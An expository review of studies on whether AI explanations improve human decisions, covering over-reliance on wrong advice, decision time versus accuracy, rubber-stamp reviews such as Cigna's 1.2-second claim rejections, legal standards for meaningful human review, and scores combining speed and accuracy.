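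Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protects patients from wrongly accepted pills. But each person saw only two trials in which the AI wrongly accepted a pill, and 15 people saw each display. The 76.7% and 83.3% therefore differ by only two correct decisions out of 30 (23 and 25). The evidence from the 22 trials per person in which the AI rightly rejected wrong pills is stronger, but it only shows that the histogram helped people follow good advice. The comparisons with unaided pharmacists are weaker still, because the bottles without AI came from a different set of images. The trials within each block also appeared in a fixed order, a limitation Lester and colleagues acknowledge.

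### Breaking down time and accuracy

The most basic breakdown reports accuracy and decision time separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. If an explanation helps people check the AI's answer, they should accept correct advice sooner and catch more of the wrong advice, even if catching it takes longer. If the explanation only makes the advice more persuasive, they will tend to accept both correct and wrong advice sooner and catch less of the wrong advice. A starting-point bias towards the AI's answer would produce much the same pattern as added persuasiveness.

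Comparing sessions with a reliable and an unreliable AI is a poor substitute for separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 doctors diagnose lung diseases with four explanation formats and two levels of AI reliability. The format affected the doctors' speed but not their accuracy, and its effect on speed depended on the AI's reliability. But both levels mixed right and wrong advice, so this result doesn't show whether any format helped doctors spend their time on the cases where the AI was wrong. The doctors were correct 97.5% of the time with the reliable AI and 95.5% with the unreliable one, so they must have caught most of the unreliable AI's mistakes.

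Researchers also need to test whether an explanation's effect differs between right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and raised the odds of a correct decision overall by about 16%. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the study gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Marusich and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, and overall accuracy barely changed.

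The second breakdown is by whether the person agrees with the AI, because average time can fall even if neither accepting nor rejecting a suggestion gets faster. Suppose the woman takes 10 seconds to accept a suggestion and 20 seconds to reject one, with or without highlights. If the highlights raise her rate of acceptance from 70% to 90%, her average time falls from 13 seconds to 11. The entire saving comes from accepting more suggestions, and whether that is an improvement depends on which ones she newly accepts.

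Crossing agreement with correctness gives four groups. For each one, a study should report the times and the number of decisions.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct: a shorter time is a gain if accuracy holds | Under-reliance: the time went into a mistake |
| AI wrong | Over-reliance: a short time suggests little checking | Correct: a longer time may be the cost of catching the error |

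The times in these groups need careful interpretation because people decide for themselves whether to agree. If an explanation persuades them to accept advice in some difficult cases where they would otherwise have rejected it, the average time for agreeing may rise even though they have not slowed down on any case.

A first choice recorded before the advice avoids this problem, since an explanation that people haven't yet seen can't influence it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them recorded a first choice. With two options, there are eight combinations of first choice, advice and final choice, each right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that use only the cases where following the AI would make a difference:

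- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of those where their first choice was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep the right answer, out of those where their first choice was right and the advice was wrong.

In the study of student dropout, Schemmer and colleagues' two measures come to 48% and 66%. Two other common measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch, would rise if people followed the AI more, whether or not it was right. Schemmer and colleagues' measures don't include time, so a study of speed should also report how long people took in each combination.

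All of these breakdowns require enough wrong advice. Suppose that when the advice is wrong, people are right about 55% of the time with advice alone and 45% with an explanation added. Researchers would need about 390 wrong-advice decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, even if every decision were independent. If each person sees two wrong suggestions, as in the X-ray experiment, that means about 195 people per group. The wrong suggestions should also cover many different cases so that one unusually easy or difficult patient can't determine the result.

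Researchers can collect more decisions made with wrong advice by making the AI wrong more often. Lester and colleagues chose images on which their model was right 79% of the time instead of its usual 98%. People who see an AI fail that often may become more suspicious of it, so they may be more accurate when the AI is wrong in the experiment than they would be at work.

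## Explanations that slow people down, and short times as a warning

An explanation can slow people down and still help them. Suppose the woman with the film reviews sees a written reason with every suggestion, and her average time rises from 20 seconds to 26. Almost any written reason would slow her a little because she has more to read, and she may have spent the extra six seconds catching wrong suggestions. In experiments that recorded both time and accuracy, some slowdowns came with better decisions and others with worse ones.

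### Slower and more accurate

Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, tested 280 people on a task based on illegal fishing. Goal recognition means inferring from behaviour what someone is trying to achieve. Each person saw eight maps of a vessel's path, estimated how likely the vessel was to be heading for each of three ports, and judged whether the Coast Guard should intercept it. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI system's predictions, and the other two each saw the predictions with a different type of explanation.

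The first explanation pointed out the part of the vessel's behaviour with the most weight of evidence, which compares how likely an observation *e* is under two hypotheses:

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*e* | port 1) / *P*(*e* | port 2)]

If a turn to the north is four times as likely from a vessel bound for port 1 as from one bound for port 2, its weight is log 4. A turn that is equally likely in both cases has a weight of zero. The second explanation added a counterfactual, describing what the vessel would have done if it had been heading elsewhere.

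The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between a person's probabilities and the truth. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives the correct port 70% and the other two 20% and 10% scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14.

Alshehri and colleagues had predicted that explanations would make people more efficient, but both groups with explanations took significantly longer than both groups without them. Judged by time, counterfactuals were a failure, yet they were the best of the three AI displays. People who saw them predicted the vessel's destination significantly better than people who saw the AI's predictions alone, mainly because they rejected fewer of the AI's correct predictions.

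People took about equally long with the two explanations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). But people who saw only the weight of evidence followed wrong predictions more often than people who saw no explanation, while people who also saw counterfactuals did not. This did not show up in the recorded times.

Unexplained predictions had made people less accurate than working alone, so the gain from counterfactuals partly offset that loss. People shown counterfactuals had only a marginal advantage over people who had no AI (p = 0.1). On the question of whether to send the Coast Guard, accuracy was much the same in all four groups. The measured time covered both questions, so people spent longer overall but improved on only one of them.

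### More accurate at the same speed

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, so it adds no text to read. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps in two experiments with specialists. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards, and in the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI between 0 and 100, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. Senoner and colleagues then repeated the factory task with 288 people recruited online.

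They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and accuracy on images without one. Only 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, so someone who approved every image would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Without heatmap → with heatmap | Factory workers | Radiologists | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 5.01 → 4.88 s | 10.71 → 10.29 s | 4.61 → 4.50 s |
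| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 → 96.3% | 79.1 → 83.8% | 81.4 → 87.6% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5 → 98.6% | 72.4 → 82.1% | 92.9 → 95.2% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4 → 96.9% | 57.7 → 50.8% | 65.8 → 79.1% |

Accuracy rose significantly in all three groups, but none of the time differences was significant. A researcher who had measured only decision time would have seen a 0.11-second difference between the two online groups and concluded that heatmaps made no difference.

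The times may be less equal than they look. A calculation from the published test results shows that the heatmaps could have made factory workers anything from 1.0 second faster to 0.7 seconds slower, and a second is a fifth of their usual time. The researchers also excluded six workers who did not finish within 35 minutes, five of whom had no heatmap. This shortened the average time for the group without heatmaps, so the heatmaps may have saved more time than the table suggests.

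The figures for wrong advice come from very few images. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The radiologists' fall from 57.7% to 50.8% may therefore reflect one or two confusing X-rays. The recorded times also cannot show how people handled these images, because each person's time was a median, which a few long decisions barely change.

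Factory workers could also check a heatmap more easily than radiologists could. They had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were judging, so they could glance at the coloured spot and see whether a part was missing. Healthy lungs differ from one another much more than faultless boards do. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they make the AI's answer easy to verify.

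### Slower, with more reliance on wrong advice

An explanation can also slow people down and make them worse at catching mistakes. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to read chest X-rays with the help of an AI. The AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant read 20 X-rays with each of four displays, in random order.

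| Display | Average time per X-ray |
|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 36.0 s |
| Suggestion and heatmap | 39.6 s |
| Suggestion and written explanation | 42.8 s |
| Suggestion, heatmap and written explanation | 43.1 s |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written explanation alone than with the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Participants took almost exactly as long with the written explanation alone as with the combined display, so decision time could not have shown that the first encouraged over-reliance and the second avoided it.

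Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was. A wrong suggestion can come with a fairly correct explanation, such as one that accurately describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with one of the more correct explanations than with none. But the correctness of the explanation had no significant effect on their time, so they did not slow down when an explanation was misleading.

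They also liked the written explanations best. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate on average than the AI with text, although both used the same model. In this experiment, a hospital could not have identified the safest display from people's preferences or their speed.

Persuasive writing can slow people without making them more careful. Marusich and colleagues had a language model explain its predictions about people's income or students' grades in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants took longest with the extreme style, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. They were no more accurate. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30% with predictions alone and 31% with neutral texts, but 23% with mildly persuasive texts and 24% with extreme ones. Those differences were not significant,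 and times varied widely within the persuasive groups. Some people may have reread the exaggerated texts because they distrusted them, while others may have been trying to find the relevant facts.

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance either. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 87 optometrists on whether to refer patients for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. They were right 51% of the time alone and 60% of the time with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Adding explanations did not raise accuracy further, and explanations generated after the model had reached its answer made the optometrists rely more on wrong recommendations.

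### No reliable change

Explanations often change neither speed nor accuracy enough for a study to detect. The 300-person experiment in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which used short if-then rules as explanations, detected no change in either. Similar times don't show whether people used the rules or ignored them. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanation, which gives little reason to think that the rules helped people find the AI's mistakes.

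*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies. Haag expressed each difference in accuracy as a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people without any AI by 0.52, a moderate effect. They did better than people with AI advice alone by only 0.09, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If the standard deviation of individual accuracy is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

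Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, for example from poorly documented random assignment. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies but 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant.

On the same scale, the published results of Senoner and colleagues come to about 1.0 for the factory workers, 0.5 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the online participants. The comparison is rough because they used balanced accuracy, but it suggests that heatmaps for visual inspection are an unusually favourable case.

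Haag's analysis covers accuracy but not time, so it doesn't show whether the small average gain came with slower decisions. Researchers need to measure both to find out. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026), a study of ophthalmologists, treats efficiency and diagnostic accuracy as separate outcomes.

### Do people who take longer decide better?

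The experiments above compare one display with another. A separate question is whether decisions that take longer are better when the display is the same. If they were, a manager could use decision time to judge how careful people are.

Alshehri and colleagues found that longer times went with slightly better predictions of the vessel's destination. The correlation between time and the Brier score was −0.18 for people who saw the weight of evidence and −0.16 for those who also saw counterfactuals, so time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores in each group. For people without AI, the correlation was −0.05 and not significant.

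In the 300-person experiment, the relationship between decision time and accuracy depended on the task. When people judged whether someone had a high income, each extra second in a participant's average decision time was associated with about one more percentage point of accuracy. When they judged whether a defendant would reoffend, slower participants were no more accurate than faster ones.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found a stronger link. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train AI agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* with different goals, such as eating dots, surviving or losing a life quickly. The researchers showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of four goals each agent was pursuing. People who spent more time in total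 tended to get more answers right (correlation 0.325), so time accounted for about 11% of the variation in accuracy.

Time was of little use for telling a right answer from a wrong one, though. There were four types of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Times for right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play from training | 53.0% | No significant difference |
| Forecast of the agent's future rewards | 34.9% | No significant difference |
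| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | Right answers took longer |
| Heatmap of the screen | 22.5% | No significant difference |

Towers and colleagues suggest that people who thought harder about the agent's next action were more likely to be right. That is possible, but people with this explanation did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, so many of their right answers were probably lucky. Also, with four separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. In the student-dropout experiment described earlier, accuracy also hardly varied with time, except that the slowest decisions were somewhat less accurate.

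The relationship between decision time and accuracy is hard to interpret because difficult cases take longer and produce more errors, while conscientious people take longer and make fewer. In the 300-person experiment, participants who left the question about their strategy blank, or wrote nonsense, had accuracy close to chance. Such people may be fast because they don't care about the task, and making them wait wouldn't necessarily change that.

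### Slowing people on purpose

Some designers treat quick agreement as the problem and build in an obstacle. Cognitive forcing is the name for designs that interrupt a person's first reaction and prompt them to think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates:

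- In one design, people made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- In another, the suggestion appeared only after a delay.
- In the third, people saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.

Other participants saw the suggestion with an explanation straight away, or had no AI at all. People relied on wrong suggestions significantly less with cognitive forcing than with the ordinary explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking.

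A researcher who counted shorter times as a benefit would reject these designs for slowing people down, which is what their designers intended. But the experiment doesn't show that extra time is enough on its own, because its main comparison pooled three designs that do different things. Making a choice first gives people their own opinion to compare with the AI's, but people may not use a delay to form one.

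Later research found a similar slowdown. According to Marusich and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways of helping people rely on language models appropriately, and some reduced over-reliance but made decisions slower. Senoner and colleagues offer explanations as an alternative to cognitive forcing. With heatmaps, their factory workers overruled more wrong advice without taking longer, but their radiologists did not.

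### 1.2 seconds a claim

Outside the laboratory, critics of automated decisions cite very short times as evidence that nobody checked the decisions. The best-known example is Cigna, an American health insurer. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system called PxDx flagged claims for tests and procedures that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors could then reject the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

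Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. Cigna also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment, but patients could still have to pay the bill.

An adult reads about four words a second, or about five words in 1.2 seconds. If the doctors were supposed to judge whether each test had been medically necessary for the particular patient, an average this short is strong evidence that they weren't doing so. The same average would support only a minor accusation if they just had to decide whether two codes matched, since the computer had already checked that and a longer look would have added little.

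The average also doesn't show that most of the rejections were wrong, because a simple rule may reject many claims correctly without anyone reading them. To find out how many were wrong, someone would have to review a sample of the rejected claims in full.

### What the law means by human review

European and British law has to distinguish decisions a person really makes from automated ones a person merely approves. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A bank could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. To prevent this, guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

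The EU's highest court extended the protection in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even when a person at the lender is involved.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act relaxed the earlier restrictions on such decisions for most kinds of data, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. These provisions took effect in February 2026. In guidance written under the earlier law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output.

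The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

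These laws require that the reviewer looked at what mattered and could have changed the outcome, but they leave organisations to decide how to show this. None of them sets a minimum time for a review.

### Minimum times and long averages

An average review time can hide very short reviews. Organisations may be tempted to use it as evidence because they already log review times. Suppose a bank employee has to check 100 loan refusals recommended by an AI system. She confirms 95 after two seconds each. She leaves the other five open for ten minutes each while she takes phone calls, then confirms those too. Her average is (95 × 2 + 5 × 600)/100 = 31.9 seconds, almost the same as that of a colleague who reads every file for 32 seconds.

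The bank could identify her by her median time, which is two seconds compared with her colleague's 32. It might respond by locking the "confirm" button for the first 30 seconds. She could then open a file, answer an email and come back when the button unlocks. Everyone's log would show at least 30 seconds, and the bank would lose the only pattern that distinguished her from her colleague.

A fixed minimum also penalises people who are quick because they are skilled or have a good tool. The factory workers with heatmaps took about five seconds a board and overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions. A ten-second minimum would have doubled their time when they had very few mistakes left to catch. The clinicians who read written explanations of X-rays took more than 40 seconds, slightly longer than those with a heatmap, and were worse at catching the AI's mistakes. No single threshold could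 have identified the careful group in both studies.

Very short times are still useful as a warning. If a reviewer has to read three pages in a file, and the log shows two seconds between opening the file and confirming the refusal, she hasn't read them. This holds only if the recorded time covers the whole review, not just the final click after she had read a batch of files.

How often she agrees with the AI can reveal more than her speed. Suppose the AI is wrong on one loan in ten, and she confirms 50 refusals in a row. The chance that all 50 were right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so she has almost certainly confirmed at least one mistake. Missing one doesn't prove she was careless. A reviewer who catches half of the AI's mistakes, and never overrules it wrongly, would agree with it 95% of the time. The chance of her confirming 50 in a row would be 0.95^50, or about 8%, and the chance of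 100 in a row would be 0.6%. The bank can measure how many mistakes she catches by slipping in some refusals it already knows to be wrong and counting how many she overturns.

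## Scores that combine time and accuracy

Some researchers combine decision time and accuracy into one score so that they can rank explanations even when the faster one leads to more errors. When they choose a formula, they also choose how many seconds an extra correct answer is worth. The common formulas give it different values, so they can rank the same two conditions in opposite orders.

### Information transfer rate

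Schmidt and Biessmann derived their score from three propositions. The quality of an explanation method should not depend on the task or the model, so a comparison must keep both the same. A good method should give people an intuitive understanding of the model's decisions. And faster, more accurate decisions indicate that people have this understanding. Their score, the information transfer rate, is

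ITR = *I*(*H*, *M*)/*t*

where *H* is the set of labels people give, *M* is the model's predictions and *t* is the average decision time in seconds. *I* is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of labels reveals about the other:

*I*(*H*, *M*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *m*) · log₂[*p*(*h*, *m*)/(*p*(*h*) · *p*(*m*))]

The sum covers every combination of a human label and a prediction. It is zero if people guess at random, and one bit if they choose between two equally common labels and match the model every time. Schmidt and Biessmann also calculated the rate against the true labels, to measure how well people did the task itself.

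They tested the score on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories and 1,024 film reviews into positive and negative. Nine workers labelled each text, and each time the software randomly showed it either plain or with three words highlighted. One highlighting method, LIME, deletes words at random and records how the model's prediction changes. The other, COVAR, is simpler and picks words that tend to occur in texts with the predicted label. The workers never saw the prediction, and timing started when they pressed a button to reveal the text.

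| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: accuracy | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books: time | 8.67 s | 8.10 s | 8.12 s |
| Books: bits per second, true labels | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |
| Films: accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Films: time | 8.91 s | 7.18 s | 6.66 s |
| Films: bits per second, true labels | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Films: bits per second, model's predictions | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |

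Both methods made workers faster and more accurate on both tasks. In a separate test on the books, random highlights lowered the rate by 4.5% compared with no highlights, so which words were highlighted probably mattered.

We can derive the film-review rates from accuracy and time alone. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, and people are right on a share *p* of each kind. Each of the two correct combinations then has probability *p*/2, each of the two wrong ones has probability (1 − *p*)/2, and every label has probability 1/2. The formula becomes

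*I* = *p* · log₂(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) · log₂(2(1 − *p*))

- No highlights: 0.780 × 0.642 − 0.220 × 1.185 = 0.240 bits, and 0.240/8.91 = 0.027 bits per second.
- COVAR: 0.845 × 0.757 − 0.155 × 1.692 = 0.378 bits, and 0.378/6.66 = 0.057 bits per second.

The published rates are slightly higher, at 0.028 and 0.060, because workers did better on positive reviews than on negative ones (92.4% against 76.8% with COVAR). Allowing for this difference gives both published rates.

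Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that explanations can more than double productivity, because the information rate against true labels rose by 113%. At these speeds, a worker labels about 315 reviews correctly per hour without highlights and 457 with COVAR, a smaller gain of 45%. The gains differ because mutual information grows faster than accuracy. Going from 78.0% to 84.5% correct adds 8% to the number of correct labels but 58% to the number of bits.

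### Wrong answers and the trust coefficient

Mutual information depends on how closely two sets of labels are related, not on whether they match. Someone who mislabels every review scores one bit, the same as someone who labels every review correctly, because anyone who knew the labels were reversed could recover the correct ones. Few people mislabel nearly every review, but they may well mislabel most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. If a researcher calculated the information rate for those reviews alone, a group with 35% correct would score the same as an equally fast group with 65% correct.

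A rate based on the model's predictions also gives higher scores to people who copy its errors. Suppose the model is right on 87% of reviews. A worker who reproduces every prediction scores one bit per review, while an equally fast worker who labels every review correctly disagrees with the model on 13% of them and scores only 0.44 bits. This ranking is reasonable for forward simulation, where the task is to predict the model, but it should be reversed for a job in which only the true label counts.

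To detect copying, Schmidt and Biessmann proposed a trust coefficient, which divides the rate against the model's predictions by the rate against the true labels. The copyist's coefficient is 1/0.44, or about 2.3, and the perfect worker's is 0.44. For the film reviews, it was 0.713 without highlights, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR. They interpret the COVAR figure as a bias towards the model's predictions, even when those predictions were wrong.

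The coefficient can't reflect how long people take to decide, although they also say it does. Both rates have the same average time in the denominator, so the time cancels out. A worker who copies the model after two seconds gets the same coefficient as one who copies it after twenty. Simple trust, the measure from the X-ray experiment, does depend on time.

The coefficient does contain information about the model's mistakes. Let the model be right on a share *m* of reviews. Let people be right on a share *a* of the reviews that the model got right and a share *b* of those it got wrong. With two labels, anyone who disagrees with a wrong prediction is right, so

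agreement with the model = *ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)

accuracy = *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*

Agreement minus accuracy is therefore (1 − *m*)(1 − 2*b*). In a balanced two-way choice where people do better than chance, the coefficient is above one only when *b* is below 50%, that is, when people repeat more than half of the model's mistakes.

Multiplying each published rate by the average time gives a number of bits, and the formula for *I* converts that number back into a percentage. This yields estimates that Schmidt and Biessmann did not report:

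| Film reviews, estimated | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 80% | 87% | 92% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 66% | 53% | 39% |

The estimates are rough because they assume that the model was right on 87% of these reviews, as it was on its full test set, and that people were equally accurate on positive and negative reviews. But the differences in the last row are large. COVAR made workers faster and more accurate on average, but apparently much less accurate on the reviews that the model got wrong. LIME also seems to have reduced accuracy on those reviews, though by less. The share that workers labelled correctly fell from about two-thirds to about half, even though LIME's coefficient stayed below one, which Schmidt and Biessmann take to mean that people did not tend to repeat the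 model's mistakes.

This pattern would appear if workers leaned towards the AI's answer from the start. They never saw that answer, but COVAR highlighted words associated with the predicted label, which gave clues to it. The pattern would also appear if workers read little except the highlighted words.

A later experiment found a similar conflict with pictures. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, asked 62 people whether faces were happy or angry. People saw only the 5% to 60% of pixels that an explanation method ranked as most important to the model. They were most accurate with a method called guided backpropagation, but with that method they also tended to give the model's wrong answer more often when it had misjudged a face. Response times were hard to interpret because people were quick both when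 the expression was obvious and when almost nothing was visible, since they could tell that they had no chance.

Biessmann and Refiano kept the proposition about fast and accurate decisions but ranked the methods by accuracy. Their shorter account of the experiment, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), gives this ranking but omits the comparison on misjudged faces.

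The information transfer rate has itself changed since 2019. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, calculated it against true labels only, partly because this can reveal when explanations lead people to follow wrong predictions. They compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences:

| Film reviews | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 80% | 84% |
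| Total time | 2,111 s | 2,084 s | 2,104 s |
| Bits per second | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Highlighted words raised accuracy in the 2019 experiment but lowered it by seven points here. The highlights here covered a tenth of the text instead of three words, and workers were already more accurate without help than in 2019, so highlights had less room to improve accuracy. The combined score in the table also hides a loss from sentence highlights, which scored the same as no highlights although workers were three points less accurate and took almost exactly as long.

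### Four scores from psychology

Psychologists have the same problem whenever they ask people to be both fast and accurate, because each participant decides which matters more. Four scores are common in their field:

| Score | Formula | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency | mean time of correct answers / share correct | Lower |
| Rate-correct | number of correct answers / total time for all answers | Higher |
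| Linear integrated speed-accuracy | mean time of correct answers + share wrong × (*S*time/*S*error) | Lower |
| Balanced integration | *z*(share correct) − *z*(mean time of correct answers) | Higher |

*S* is a standard deviation, and *z* is the distance from the average in standard deviations.

Townsend and Ashby proposed inverse efficiency, which divides response time by the share of correct answers, in 1978. In *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011) advise against relying on it alone. The division multiplies the time by 1.1 at 90% accuracy, 1.4 at 70% and 1.7 at 60%, so the penalty for errors grows faster as accuracy falls. It also adds noise. In a study of how quickly people recognise 38,335 French words, word frequency explained 33% of the variation in response times but only 12% of the variation in inverse efficiency. It explained both equally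 well only for words that at least 90% of people recognised, and Bruyer and Brysbaert recommend not using the score when accuracy is below 90%.

In most studies of AI explanations, accuracy is below this level, and many collect only about 20 decisions per person, so two chance errors lower a person's accuracy by ten percentage points. Bruyer and Brysbaert also point out that Townsend and Ashby had warned against using the inverse efficiency score when there is a speed-accuracy trade-off, a warning many later users ignored. The score can mostly reflect speed. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, which covers tests of people's sense of number, reports that inverse efficiency correlated much more strongly with response time than with accuracy.

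The rate-correct score, which Woltz and Was proposed in 2006, is easy to interpret because it is the number of correct answers per second of work. When right and wrong answers take equally long, it equals one divided by inverse efficiency, so both scores give the same ranking. Vandierendonck (2018), in *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching*, compared scores on 13 experiments and recommends avoiding the rate-correct score. The score was less efficient at detecting effects present in the times or errors, and it more often showed strong effects that neither supported.

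The linear integrated score comes from Vandierendonck (2016), in *A comparison of methods to combine speed and accuracy measures of performance*. It adds a time penalty for errors, scaled by the ratio of the standard deviation of times to that of errors. These standard deviations can measure how much single answers vary or how much averages vary between people and conditions. With 10% errors, the standard deviation of single answers, each scored 0 or 1, is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30. Vandierendonck's worked example has 10% errors but uses a standard deviation of 0.05, which turns a mean time of 500 milliseconds into a score of 700. Using 0.30 would give 533.

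This ambiguity persists in *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant* (2025), which describes the two quantities only as "overall" standard deviations. According to Liesefeld and Janczyk's published correction (2022), a copy-editing mistake put the wrong kind of standard deviation into a paper about the difference.

In *Same same but different*, Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022) defend the balanced integration score, which always uses standard deviations of averages. They used the drift-diffusion model to simulate 1,000 experiments in which two conditions differed only in caution. Average times and the linear integrated score each differed significantly in 85% of the experiments, while the balanced score differed in only 6.7%, close to the 5% expected by chance. When the conditions differed in drift rate instead, the balanced score detected the difference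 in 96% of experiments. The linear score behaved the same way when they calculated it with standard deviations of averages.

Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, found that realistic trade-offs between speed and accuracy affected every score, including balanced integration. Liesefeld and Janczyk traced part of this result to mistakes in the calculation, which used the times of wrong answers and the standard deviations of single answers. After they corrected these mistakes, trade-offs still affected balanced integration, but less than the other scores. Vandierendonck also objected, correctly, that a balanced integration score of 0.5 in one study can't be compared with 0.5 in another, because the average score is zero in every sample.

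Some scores that combine time and accuracy are designed to cancel out changes in caution. This is useful to a psychologist who wants to measure ability regardless of whether someone rushed, but it can be a drawback when judging explanations. If an explanation makes doctors rush, their patients suffer from the extra errors, yet such a score will show little or no difference.

### 95% in 10 seconds against 85% in 8

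Suppose people take 10 seconds to label a film review without highlights and get 95% right, but take 8 seconds with highlights and get 85% right. Suppose also that right and wrong answers take equally long. For the two standardised scores, suppose that time averages 9 seconds across the whole study, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and that accuracy averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

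| Score | 95% in 10 s | 85% in 8 s | Better condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency | 10/0.95 = 10.5 s | 8/0.85 = 9.4 s | Faster |
| Rate-correct | 0.95/10 = 0.095 per s | 0.85/8 = 0.106 per s | Faster |
| Linear integrated | 10 + 0.05 × 2/0.10 = 11 s | 8 + 0.15 × 2/0.10 = 11 s | Tie |
| Balanced integration | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | Tie |
| Information transfer rate | 0.714/10 = 0.071 bits per s | 0.390/8 = 0.049 bits per s | Slower |

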